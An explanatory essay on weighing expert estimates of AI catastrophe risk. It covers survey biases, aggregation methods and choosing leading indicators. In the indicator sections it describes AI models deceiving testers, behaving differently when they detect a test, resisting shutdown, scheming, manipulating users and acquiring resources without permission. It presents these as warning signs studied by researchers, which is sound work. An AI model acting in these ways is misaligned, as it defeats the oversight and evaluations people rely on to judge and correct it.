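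The experts in this survey are people who publish AI research. They know how AI systems work, but that doesn't make them experts on extinction or forecasting. Researchers at the leading AI companies see new systems first, but according to the survey paper they are probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the surveyed venues.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply think like those who don't. But people who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of its question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only about 34% of those invited would hold that view, and the median among everyone invited would be below 10%. Nobody knows the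 real ratio. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the response rates of worried and unworried researchers without knowing what those who didn't reply think.

An older survey shows how much the choice of group can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human jobs and estimate the chance that this would end in existential catastrophe (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

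| Group | Response rate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

The first two groups had been to conferences that Müller and Bostrom helped to organise. They replied most often and were the most worried, so the combined figure of 18% mostly reflects their answers. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, the figure would have been about 12%. The groups agreed much more closely about timing, with median dates between 2040 and 2050.

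The views of people who choose to attend an event about AI risk can differ even more from those of the field as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of about 50% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer from AI researchers in 2023 was 5%.

### What the question asks

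AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor is possible when machines can fully automate every occupation. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts give each a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
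|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap also existed in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median of 100 years until full automation and 45 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

In the latest survey, the forecast date for full automation of all occupations is 56 years later than the date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the occupation date should be no later than the task date. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology. But Sandkühler and colleagues describe the question as being about when occupations become fully automatable, which doesn't depend on whether employers automate them. According to Portfolio,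 the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

Planning around 2042 would therefore be a mistake. The direction of change is better evidence, since AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical and both dates have moved earlier. But AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, so part of the shift between those surveys could come from asking different people. The date for full automation moved by 48 years in the same period, so at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by 24 years or more.

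The extinction estimates also changed less than the median suggests. The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next even when few people have changed their minds. In the pooled 2024 answers, the median would have been below 10% if 2% of respondents had said 5% instead of 10%.

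The format of a question can also change the mean answer without changing the median. In one question from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as on the direct question, but the mean was 9% instead of 16.2%. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have discouraged very high answers.

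Vaguer survey questions produce more alarming headlines. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly two-thirds of them found it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could call that plausible. When Cybernews asked for probabilities, just over 40% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

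Low estimates can also mislead. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania points out that some optimists may be assuming that governments will restrict AI. If so, their optimism is not a reason against restricting it.

The Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted one of its own questions in the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. It could score that question in 2030, whereas no neutral judge could say which scenario had come true. A reader pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a party that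 expects 45% of the vote doesn't have a 45% chance of winning. The Institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

To recover the probability, one would need to know how the panel would vote in each case. Suppose a share a would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and a share b would choose it anyway. If experts reported the share they expected on average, the probability of rapid progress is

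(0.23 − b) / (a − b).

With a = 80% and b = 5%, the result is 24%, close to what the Institute first reported. If b is 20% because many panelists are easily impressed, the result is only 5%.

### What feedback can change

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, and on average gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest average probability, 21.5%.

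The rounds of feedback are meant to let experts learn from each other's reasoning and to remove disagreements that exist only because people understood a definition differently. Anonymity should stop people from deferring to famous names, but seeing the group's answers may still pull them towards the middle, which would narrow the spread without anyone having learned anything. A change between rounds is therefore most useful when the person who changed gives a new reason. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so others can check how the answers moved. The experts were still far from agreeing on priorities. Only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

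Feedback cannot make the 10% figures comparable with extinction estimates. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion (about the cost of a very severe hurricane), or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. They warn that these thresholds may not be equally bad and that small changes to them could move some risks above or below 10%.

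It's also hard to turn the 24 ratings into one overall risk. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be 21.5%. Some overlap is certain, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in two categories. Researchers who want an overall figure need to ask experts for it directly.

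### Whether interests should count against an expert

Staff at AI companies earn money from AI, which could lead them either to play down the danger of their product or to exaggerate its power. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk.

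Nanda's remark suggests a non-financial bias among lab staff. People who decide that working at a lab makes things worse tend to leave or never join, so those who remain are more likely to think the risk is manageable. Palisade's sample leans the other way because Palisade recruited through its own contacts, the people who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

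Some evidence suggests that lab staff hold different views from other experts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading labs. But in the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five leading companies, so a difference specific to the labs might not show up in these results.

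Discounting lab staff would also have made forecasts worse in recent years, since nearly everyone underestimated AI progress and company leaders were the main exception. They know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. It seems reasonable to listen to them about what AI will soon be able to do, and to be more careful when they say their own company can keep AI safe.

Outside evaluators can also depend on the labs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and METR needs the company's permission to return. METR's conclusion may well be right, but the redaction prevents anyone else from checking it, which is a stronger reason for caution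 than METR's motives.

Public sceptics and people known for predicting doom could both lose audiences and reputations by changing their minds. Money can also be involved. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Hanania's post about which experts to trust, and Epoch AI notes that Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. These incentives don't show that anyone is wrong. In the 2025 survey described earlier, people with short and long timelines forecast about equally well, which is evidence against discounting either side as a group.

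There is more reason to discount experts' views when they entered a field because they were already worried. Suppose 10% of computer scientists think AI is very dangerous, and that these people are 20 times as likely as the others to go into AI safety. Then 69% of safety researchers will think AI is very dangerous because of who joined the field, even if studying the subject never changes anybody's mind.

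But self-selection also affects the other experts one might consult. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a reason not to help build it, so AI researchers may be less worried than they would be if jobs were assigned at random. People who think the risk is negligible rarely spend years studying it, so excluding worried experts would also exclude much of the knowledge about it. The tournament's superforecasters are a useful comparison because nobody selected them for their views on AI, and they were much less worried. Given this self-selection, it is reasonable to ignore how many safety researchers are worried while still considering their arguments.

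### Mean, median or odds

After deciding whom to include, a funder still has to combine the estimates into one number. People often avoid this by reporting only one side's estimate. Saeri and colleagues, for example, give the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as roughly 3%, which was the specialists' median, and don't mention the superforecasters' 0.38% alongside it.

Suppose one expert says 20% and another says 0.1%. Their mean is about 10%, and with only two estimates the median is the same. Another method averages the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For n experts with odds o₁ to oₙ, the geometric mean of odds is

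o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

and the combined probability is o / (1 + o). Here the odds are 0.25 and 0.001. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.0158, or a probability of about 1.6%, less than a sixth of the mean.

The methods differ because they fit different explanations of why the experts disagree. The mean is right if one expert is correct and the funder can't tell which, since a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1% give an overall risk of about 10%. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same number with random errors that tend to multiply the odds (by 3 or by a third, say) instead of adding a few percentage points.

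Disagreement about AI risk comes partly from different views of how the world works and partly from noise. Some people think an AI system would have a reason to kill everyone and others don't, and that kind of disagreement favours using the mean. But estimates in the tournament's public survey were far lower when the question asked for odds, and that difference looks much more like noise.

Each method also has a weakness. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, and a single low estimate can sharply lower the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be 10%, but the odds method would give 0.05%. A single answer of 0% would bring the odds method to zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it conceals them. According to Hanania, a quarter of respondents in the December 2024 survey gave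 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The median would still be 10% if everyone in the top quarter had said 90%.

Suppose both experts learn of evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each multiplies their odds by four, so the 20% becomes 50% and the 0.1% becomes 0.4%. Conveniently, the odds method gives 6% whether the funder combines the estimates before or after this update. With the mean, combining before the update gives 31% and combining after it gives 25%. The difference disappears if the funder also gives more weight to the first expert, who had thought the evidence more likely to appear, but people who average estimates seldom do this.

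The choice of method matters less when estimates are closer together. For the tournament's 0.38% and 3%, the mean is 1.7% and the odds method gives 1.1%. A funder could report both and see whether any decision depends on the difference. The best average for forming a belief may not be the best number to act on, since that depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

### Weighting experts by testing them

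All these averages can give some experts more weight than others. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a procedure for choosing the weights, called the classical model, which risk analysts have used for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. It works like this:

1. Experts answer the questions of interest and also a set of test questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true value should fall below the low one 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the high one 95% of the time.
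2. The analyst measures calibration. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s, by adding up s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals. Multiplying the sum by twice the number of test questions gives a statistic that approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.
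3. The analyst measures informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the whole range of plausible answers.
4. The weight is the calibration score multiplied by the informativeness score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.
5. The analyst takes the weighted mean of the experts' distributions on the questions of interest.

Suppose Amir and Beth each answer ten test questions. One true value falls outside Amir's ranges, and his four intervals contain one, four, five and zero true values, which gives him a calibration score of 0.68. Four fall outside Beth's ranges, and her intervals contain two, three, three and two, for a score of 0.10. Even if Beth's ranges are narrow enough to double Amir's informativeness score, he gets 77% of the weight and she gets 23%. If Amir gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and Beth gives it 20%, their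 weighted mean is 4.6%, compared with an unweighted mean of 10%.

With so few questions, luck strongly affects the weights. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1, because the score is the probability that such an expert would do at least that badly by chance. So if two experts are both perfectly calibrated, one will score at least four times as high as the other about a quarter of the time. Equal weights ignore real differences in skill, but they also keep luck from affecting the weights.

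To test whether weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally, researchers set the weights using some test questions and check the combined estimates on others. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke did this for 33 studies in 2017, and performance weights did better in most of them. In 2008, Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in a smaller set of studies. Performance weights are probably somewhat better when the test questions closely resemble the questions of interest, but that condition is hard to meet for AI risk.

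Karger and colleagues recommend short-run questions whose answers correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other. For AI risk, an analyst could ask how many serious incidents a public database will record next quarter, how often the next major model will try to get around restrictions in a published safety test, or how much novices' performance will improve with AI help in a laboratory trial whose results aren't out yet. Adding questions about government responses, such as whether regulators will delay a release, would make it less likely that one surprise about the pace of AI affects every answer.

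Good performance on such questions would justify giving more weight to forecasts of cyberattacks or misuse over the next few years, but it would be much weaker evidence for trusting forecasts of extinction by 2100. Tests of this kind could still improve formal risk models, which Jackson and colleagues say are hard to build partly because it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

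### Counting the same opinion twice

Adding experts helps only if they bring separate information. Suppose the starting estimate is 1%, and two experts each say 10% after studying the question. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11. If the experts studied unrelated evidence, multiplying the odds by 11 twice gives a combined estimate of 55%. If the second expert simply trusted the first, the combined estimate is 10%.

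Most cases fall between these two. The earlier formula for correlated questions implies that 1,489 researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide only about as much information as ten whose errors are independent. The narrow confidence interval around a large survey's average therefore shows how precisely the survey measured opinion in the field, but that opinion could still be wrong.

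The AI safety world is particularly prone to this problem because it is small. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, three prominent people who became more alarmed in late 2026. Christiano and Cotra are married, and Cotra works at METR, whose report on Anthropic was the most influential new evidence behind the wider alarm. All three may have thought it through for themselves, but a funder who treated them as three separate warnings would probably count some of the evidence more than once.

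Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts extinction question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes news reports of the AI Impacts surveys, so their agreement adds very little to the surveys' findings.

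One remedy is to ask experts both for the estimate they would give if they knew nobody else's opinion and for the one they actually believe. Deferring to wiser colleagues may make the second estimate better, but the first is the one to use when combining experts' estimates. In a Delphi study, first-round answers serve a similar purpose because the experts haven't yet seen what the others think. Neither method makes the estimates fully independent, since experts have usually read each other's work for years.

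Another remedy is to group estimates by their source. If eight people give 20% because they all rely on one model of AI progress, and two others give 1% for separate reasons, the mean of the ten is 16%. Counting the eight as a single estimate lowers the mean to 7%. That gives the eight too little weight if some of them checked the model carefully before adopting it. A fair figure would then be between 7% and 16%, depending on how many of them would have noticed if the model was wrong.

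## What makes an indicator worth watching

Asking more experts adds little to a forecast when they have all read the same arguments. A new measurement can add more, so governments and safety teams track training runs, test scores and incidents. They still have to decide which of these would give a useful warning.

### What counts as a leading indicator

A leading indicator is something people can measure now that changes before the target event and makes the event more or less likely in their estimate. To put this exactly, let E be the target event happening at least L months from now, K everything the observer already knows, and x a new reading. The measurement is a leading indicator of E, with a lead time of L, if some possible reading gives

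P(E | x and K) ≠ P(E | K).

The formula includes K because a measurement that repeats known information adds nothing. If a funder already knows how a model did on one programming test, the model's score on a nearly identical test will not change the funder's estimate, even if both tests measure ability very well.

A lagging indicator changes only during or after the event. Insurance payouts for a blackout caused by AI would confirm how bad it was, but nobody could use them to prevent it.

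A leading indicator does not have to cause what it predicts. A falling barometer signals a storm but does not cause it, and tampering with the barometer will not stop the storm. Similarly, if a developer trains a model until it no longer shows one outward sign of deception, the indicator improves but the danger may be the same. Some causes, such as an AI system's goals, make poor indicators because nobody can measure them directly.

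A threshold, such as "pause training if the score passes 50%", is a decision about how to respond to a reading, so two teams can watch the same indicator and set different thresholds.

A mere correlate has tracked what is being forecast in the past but adds nothing to what the observer already knows. Attendance at AI conferences, for example, may have grown along with AI models' abilities, but someone who has tested this year's models learns nothing more about them by counting attendees.

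Training compute, the amount of computation that goes into making a model, fits the definition well. It changes before the model exists, and it is one cause of the model's abilities. Its weakness is that it is predictable, so it gives forecasters new information only when it departs from the expected path. If everyone expects the largest training run to be four times bigger next year, and it is, nobody has a reason to change their estimate.

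A benchmark score is a proxy for an ability, so it is a leading indicator of catastrophe only if dangerous abilities tend to follow the one it tests. The next section covers how well such scores have worked.

If testers catch a model deceiving them, the value of that evidence depends on how they set up the test. If they told the model to achieve its goal at any cost, many harmless models might deceive them too, so the result would hardly distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

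A serious incident can be a leading indicator of something worse, depending on a person's view of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of AI doom at 3%. She would still say 3% if a cyberattack killed or injured a hundred people, so the attack would not be an indicator for her. An incident could even lower the risk by persuading governments to act.

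### What a good indicator needs

An indicator is worth watching only if its readings differ depending on whether a catastrophe is coming. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. Suppose the risk is 5%, and an alarm would go off before 40% of catastrophes but also in 8.4% of cases where none follows. The likelihood ratio is 40/8.4, or about 4.75. The starting odds are 1 to 19, so after the alarm they are 4.75 to 19, which is a probability of 20%. People who ask only whether a dangerous AI system would behave in a certain way are estimating the 40%. They also need to estimate the 8.4% by asking how often a safe system would behave the same way.

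The warning must also come early enough for people to act. Suppose a hazardous ability doubles every d months and a response, such as passing a law, takes R months. People then have to start responding when the ability is at 2^(−R/d) of the hazardous level. If the doubling time is seven months, the long-run pace on METR's chart, and the response takes 21 months, they have to start at one-eighth of that level. If the doubling time fell to four months, they would have to start at about one thirty-eighth, when the danger would look remote to most people.

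An indicator's link to AI risk should have an explanation that would still hold under new conditions, since future AI systems will differ from the ones in which people first noticed the pattern. For example, many safety researchers expect AI systems to resist shutdown because a system that is off can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. This argument doesn't depend on how developers build the system. An unexplained pattern found by comparing past models might disappear with the next change in training methods.

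An indicator is more useful if it can be measured often and cheaply, because delays in noticing a change leave less time to respond. If testers take a reading every T months, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average. An annual survey of researchers is therefore a poor way to notice something that could change within months. A laboratory trial with human volunteers may be a much better measure of what AI lets people do, but it can take so long that developers have replaced the models by the time the results come out.

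Finally, an indicator must stay meaningful once people watch it. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, which raises the score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Models can also change their behaviour when they detect a test, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists this among the behaviours that researchers have already documented.

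A test can become useless as an indicator if dangerous models get better at recognising it. Suppose 80% of dangerous models try to deceive their testers, who catch half of them, so the alarm goes off for 40% of dangerous models. If the testers also wrongly flag 8% of safe models, the likelihood ratio is 5. If dangerous models then get better at recognising the test and the testers catch only one deceiver in ten, the alarm goes off for 8% of dangerous models, the same rate as for safe ones, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. There are also fewer alarms than before, which an observer could easily mistake for progress.

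Hardly any measurement meets all these requirements. Training compute gives long notice but usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A disaster caused by AI might have a high ratio but come too late. It therefore makes sense to watch several indicators with different weaknesses.

### Scoring an indicator before the event

Nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to compare indicators, because people can estimate in advance how much each one would change their minds. Let r be someone's current estimate of the risk, p the chance that the indicator fires, r₁ the estimate if it does and r₀ the estimate if it doesn't. The expected squared shift is

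p(r₁ − r)² + (1 − p)(r₀ − r)².

The current estimate must equal the average of the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities: r = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. So if an alarm would raise someone's estimate, the absence of an alarm must lower it at least slightly.

The table compares three invented indicators for a person who puts the risk at 5%.

| Indicator | Chance of firing | Risk if it fires | Risk if not | Expected squared shift | Share of maximum |
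|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional alarm | 10% | 20% | 3.3% | 0.0025 | 8.5% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| Near-proof | 0.1% | 90% | 4.9% | 0.0007 | 1.2% |

The occasional alarm has 25 times the expected squared shift of the coin-flip indicator, though it fires only one time in ten. The near-proof indicator has by far the highest likelihood ratio, about 171, but it will probably never fire. It may still be worth watching if that takes little effort, because its firing would be strong evidence.

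The expected squared shift is also how much the person's Brier score should improve. With an estimate of 5%, the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. After a reading from the occasional alarm, it falls to 0.0450 on average.

The last column uses the measure that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, call value of information. It replaces each squared shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a change from r to a new estimate s, this is

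s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

Averaging it over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected improvement in the person's logarithmic score. By this formula, the occasional alarm is worth 16 times as much as the coin flip, not 25 times. The value also depends on how uncertain the person was initially, since somebody who puts the risk at one in a million has very little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore calculate the share of maximum, which is the value divided by what the person would gain from being certain whether the event will happen.

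Both formulas measure changes of belief, but a change of belief helps a decision-maker only if it could change their decision. The lecture *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella costs $5, getting caught in the rain without one costs $50, and the chance of rain is 30%. Someone without a forecast should carry the umbrella, at a cost of $5. With a perfect forecast they would carry it only on rainy days, at an average cost of $1.50, so the forecast is worth up to $3.50. But a forecast that could only move the chance of rain to 20% or 40% would be worth nothing, because they should carry the umbrella either way. Similarly, a funder who would change plans only if the risk passed 10% could use the occasional alarm but not the coin flip.

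A single number can also hide what someone has learned. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probability is not always the best tool. Suppose someone thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 9% and states 5%. A study that narrowed the range to between 4% and 6% and left the estimate at 5% would score zero on both formulas, although the person would know much more.

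### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of finding informative indicators. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise this estimate a lot. Most did this for three successive dates, with each event building on the previous one, and the researchers called the result a conditional tree. A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

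Eight forecasters, all but one of them official superforecasters, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick estimates and rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views to draw up a shortlist. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

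The table shows the five best questions from the interviews and the two best from the forecasting sites.

| Event | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems deny many people access to their money, elections, the internet or housing | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
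| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Sites | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 | Sites | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

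The comparison favoured the interviews, because most of their questions had passed a filter designed to find informative ones, while the researchers chose the sites' questions mainly for their popularity. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues had added two interview questions at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, averaging 0.14%, while the ten questions from the sites averaged 0.12%. Much of the interviews' advantage may therefore come from the filter, and a filter might also find good questions among the hundreds on the sites. The filter was not very reliable, though, since the question about a million deaths missed the original shortlist and the researchers added it later.

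With so few forecasters, one person can determine the ranking. The question about AI systems denying people access scored high partly because of one strongly positive opinion, and without it the average for the 2030 interview questions would be about a third lower. The researchers also compared each question with the same person's other answers. The question about a million deaths was barely above average, at 0.08 standard deviations, while the highest, at 0.67, was a question about high spending on computing power combined with poor progress on AI safety. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that asking people what would change their minds helps, but little evidence about which indicator is best.

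The experts' ratings are weaker evidence still, since only four to six experts rated each question. The most informative event for them was the absence of any aligned AGI by 2070, which scored 14.7% of the maximum, compared with 0.37% among the superforecasters. On average, the experts would lower their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by about a fifth if extinction-level pathogens became feasible. Perhaps they thought someone other than an AI would use the pathogens first, but with five people the drop could easily be noise.

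All these scores also depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. Many of the forecasters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability. For example, someone might put the total risk at 5% but give an event a 40% chance and put the risk after that event at 20%, which alone contributes 8%. The survey software asked people to correct such answers, but a coherent answer can still be wrong, and there is little research on whether conditional forecasts are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the forecasters again from 2030, when the first questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted, though this wouldn't test whether their view of the risk is right.

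A high score also doesn't mean an indicator gives useful warning. The highest-scoring question in the table can't resolve to yes until a million people have died, which is too late to warn of that disaster. The formulas leave out lead time, cost and gaming, so a funder has to check those separately.

When the researchers sorted the questions by topic, concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the questions from the interviews but only 7% of those from the forecasting sites. Nearly half of the sites' questions were about the pace of AI progress. People who follow AI risk through popular forecasting questions will therefore hear much more about what AI can do than about whether it is causing harm.

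### Indicators that could settle a disagreement

An indicator that would change one person's mind may not help resolve a dispute. In April and May 2023, the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

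The participants discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes were often due to events outside the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk received after GPT-4's release.

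Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Adversarial collaborations in other subjects also rarely end with one side giving in. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had completed such projects. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

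The participants also looked for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

The figure is so small for a mathematical reason. Each person's current estimate is the average of their possible future estimates. If two people agree on how likely a crux event is, the average future gap between them must equal the current gap, unless one outcome would reverse which of them has the higher estimate. So a question about the event can be expected to narrow their disagreement only if they also disagree about how likely the event is.

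Suppose Elif puts the risk at 20% and Farid puts it at 1%. Elif thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities, and would move to 23% if they did and 8% if they didn't. Farid thinks the chance is 20%, and would move to 3% if they did and 0.5% if they didn't. The gap between them would then be 20 points if testers found the abilities and 7.5 if they didn't. If they average their estimates of that chance to 50%, the expected gap is 13.75 points, down from 19. This would be an excellent crux because Elif and Farid expect very different things in the near future, which the two real groups mostly did not. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle such a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

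A crux can still be valuable to each side for different reasons. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would become more worried if testers demonstrated dangerous abilities. The worried group would be reassured if several more years passed without such a demonstration. For at least half of each group, the answer to some question was worth at least 5–10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For a worried participant who put the risk at 25%, that question might concern an event that has a 20% chance of happening and would lower their estimate to 6.2%. For a sceptic who put the risk at 1%, it might concern an equally likely event that would raise their estimate to 3.37%.

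Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. It would be a poor indicator for a funder because the funder could end up counting the same evidence twice.

Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future, and indicators that resolve by 2030 can't do much to settle that part of it. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

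The eight forecasters who rated the conditional-tree questions had also taken part in the collaboration, so the two Institute studies support each other less than independent studies would. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder helped find those who were worried about AI. The 5% figure therefore applies to these participants and the questions they thought of, and someone may still find a better crux.

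### A list of warning signs for loss of control

For the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. An indicator is a behaviour that would in theory signal a threat, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour is happening. The threat they consider is loss of control, in which an AI system goes beyond its limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results.

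The list grew out of four closed meetings of AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with interviews and two crisis simulations. It has seven indicators:

- scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the operators' goals
- manipulating vulnerable users or human operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
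- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment after release

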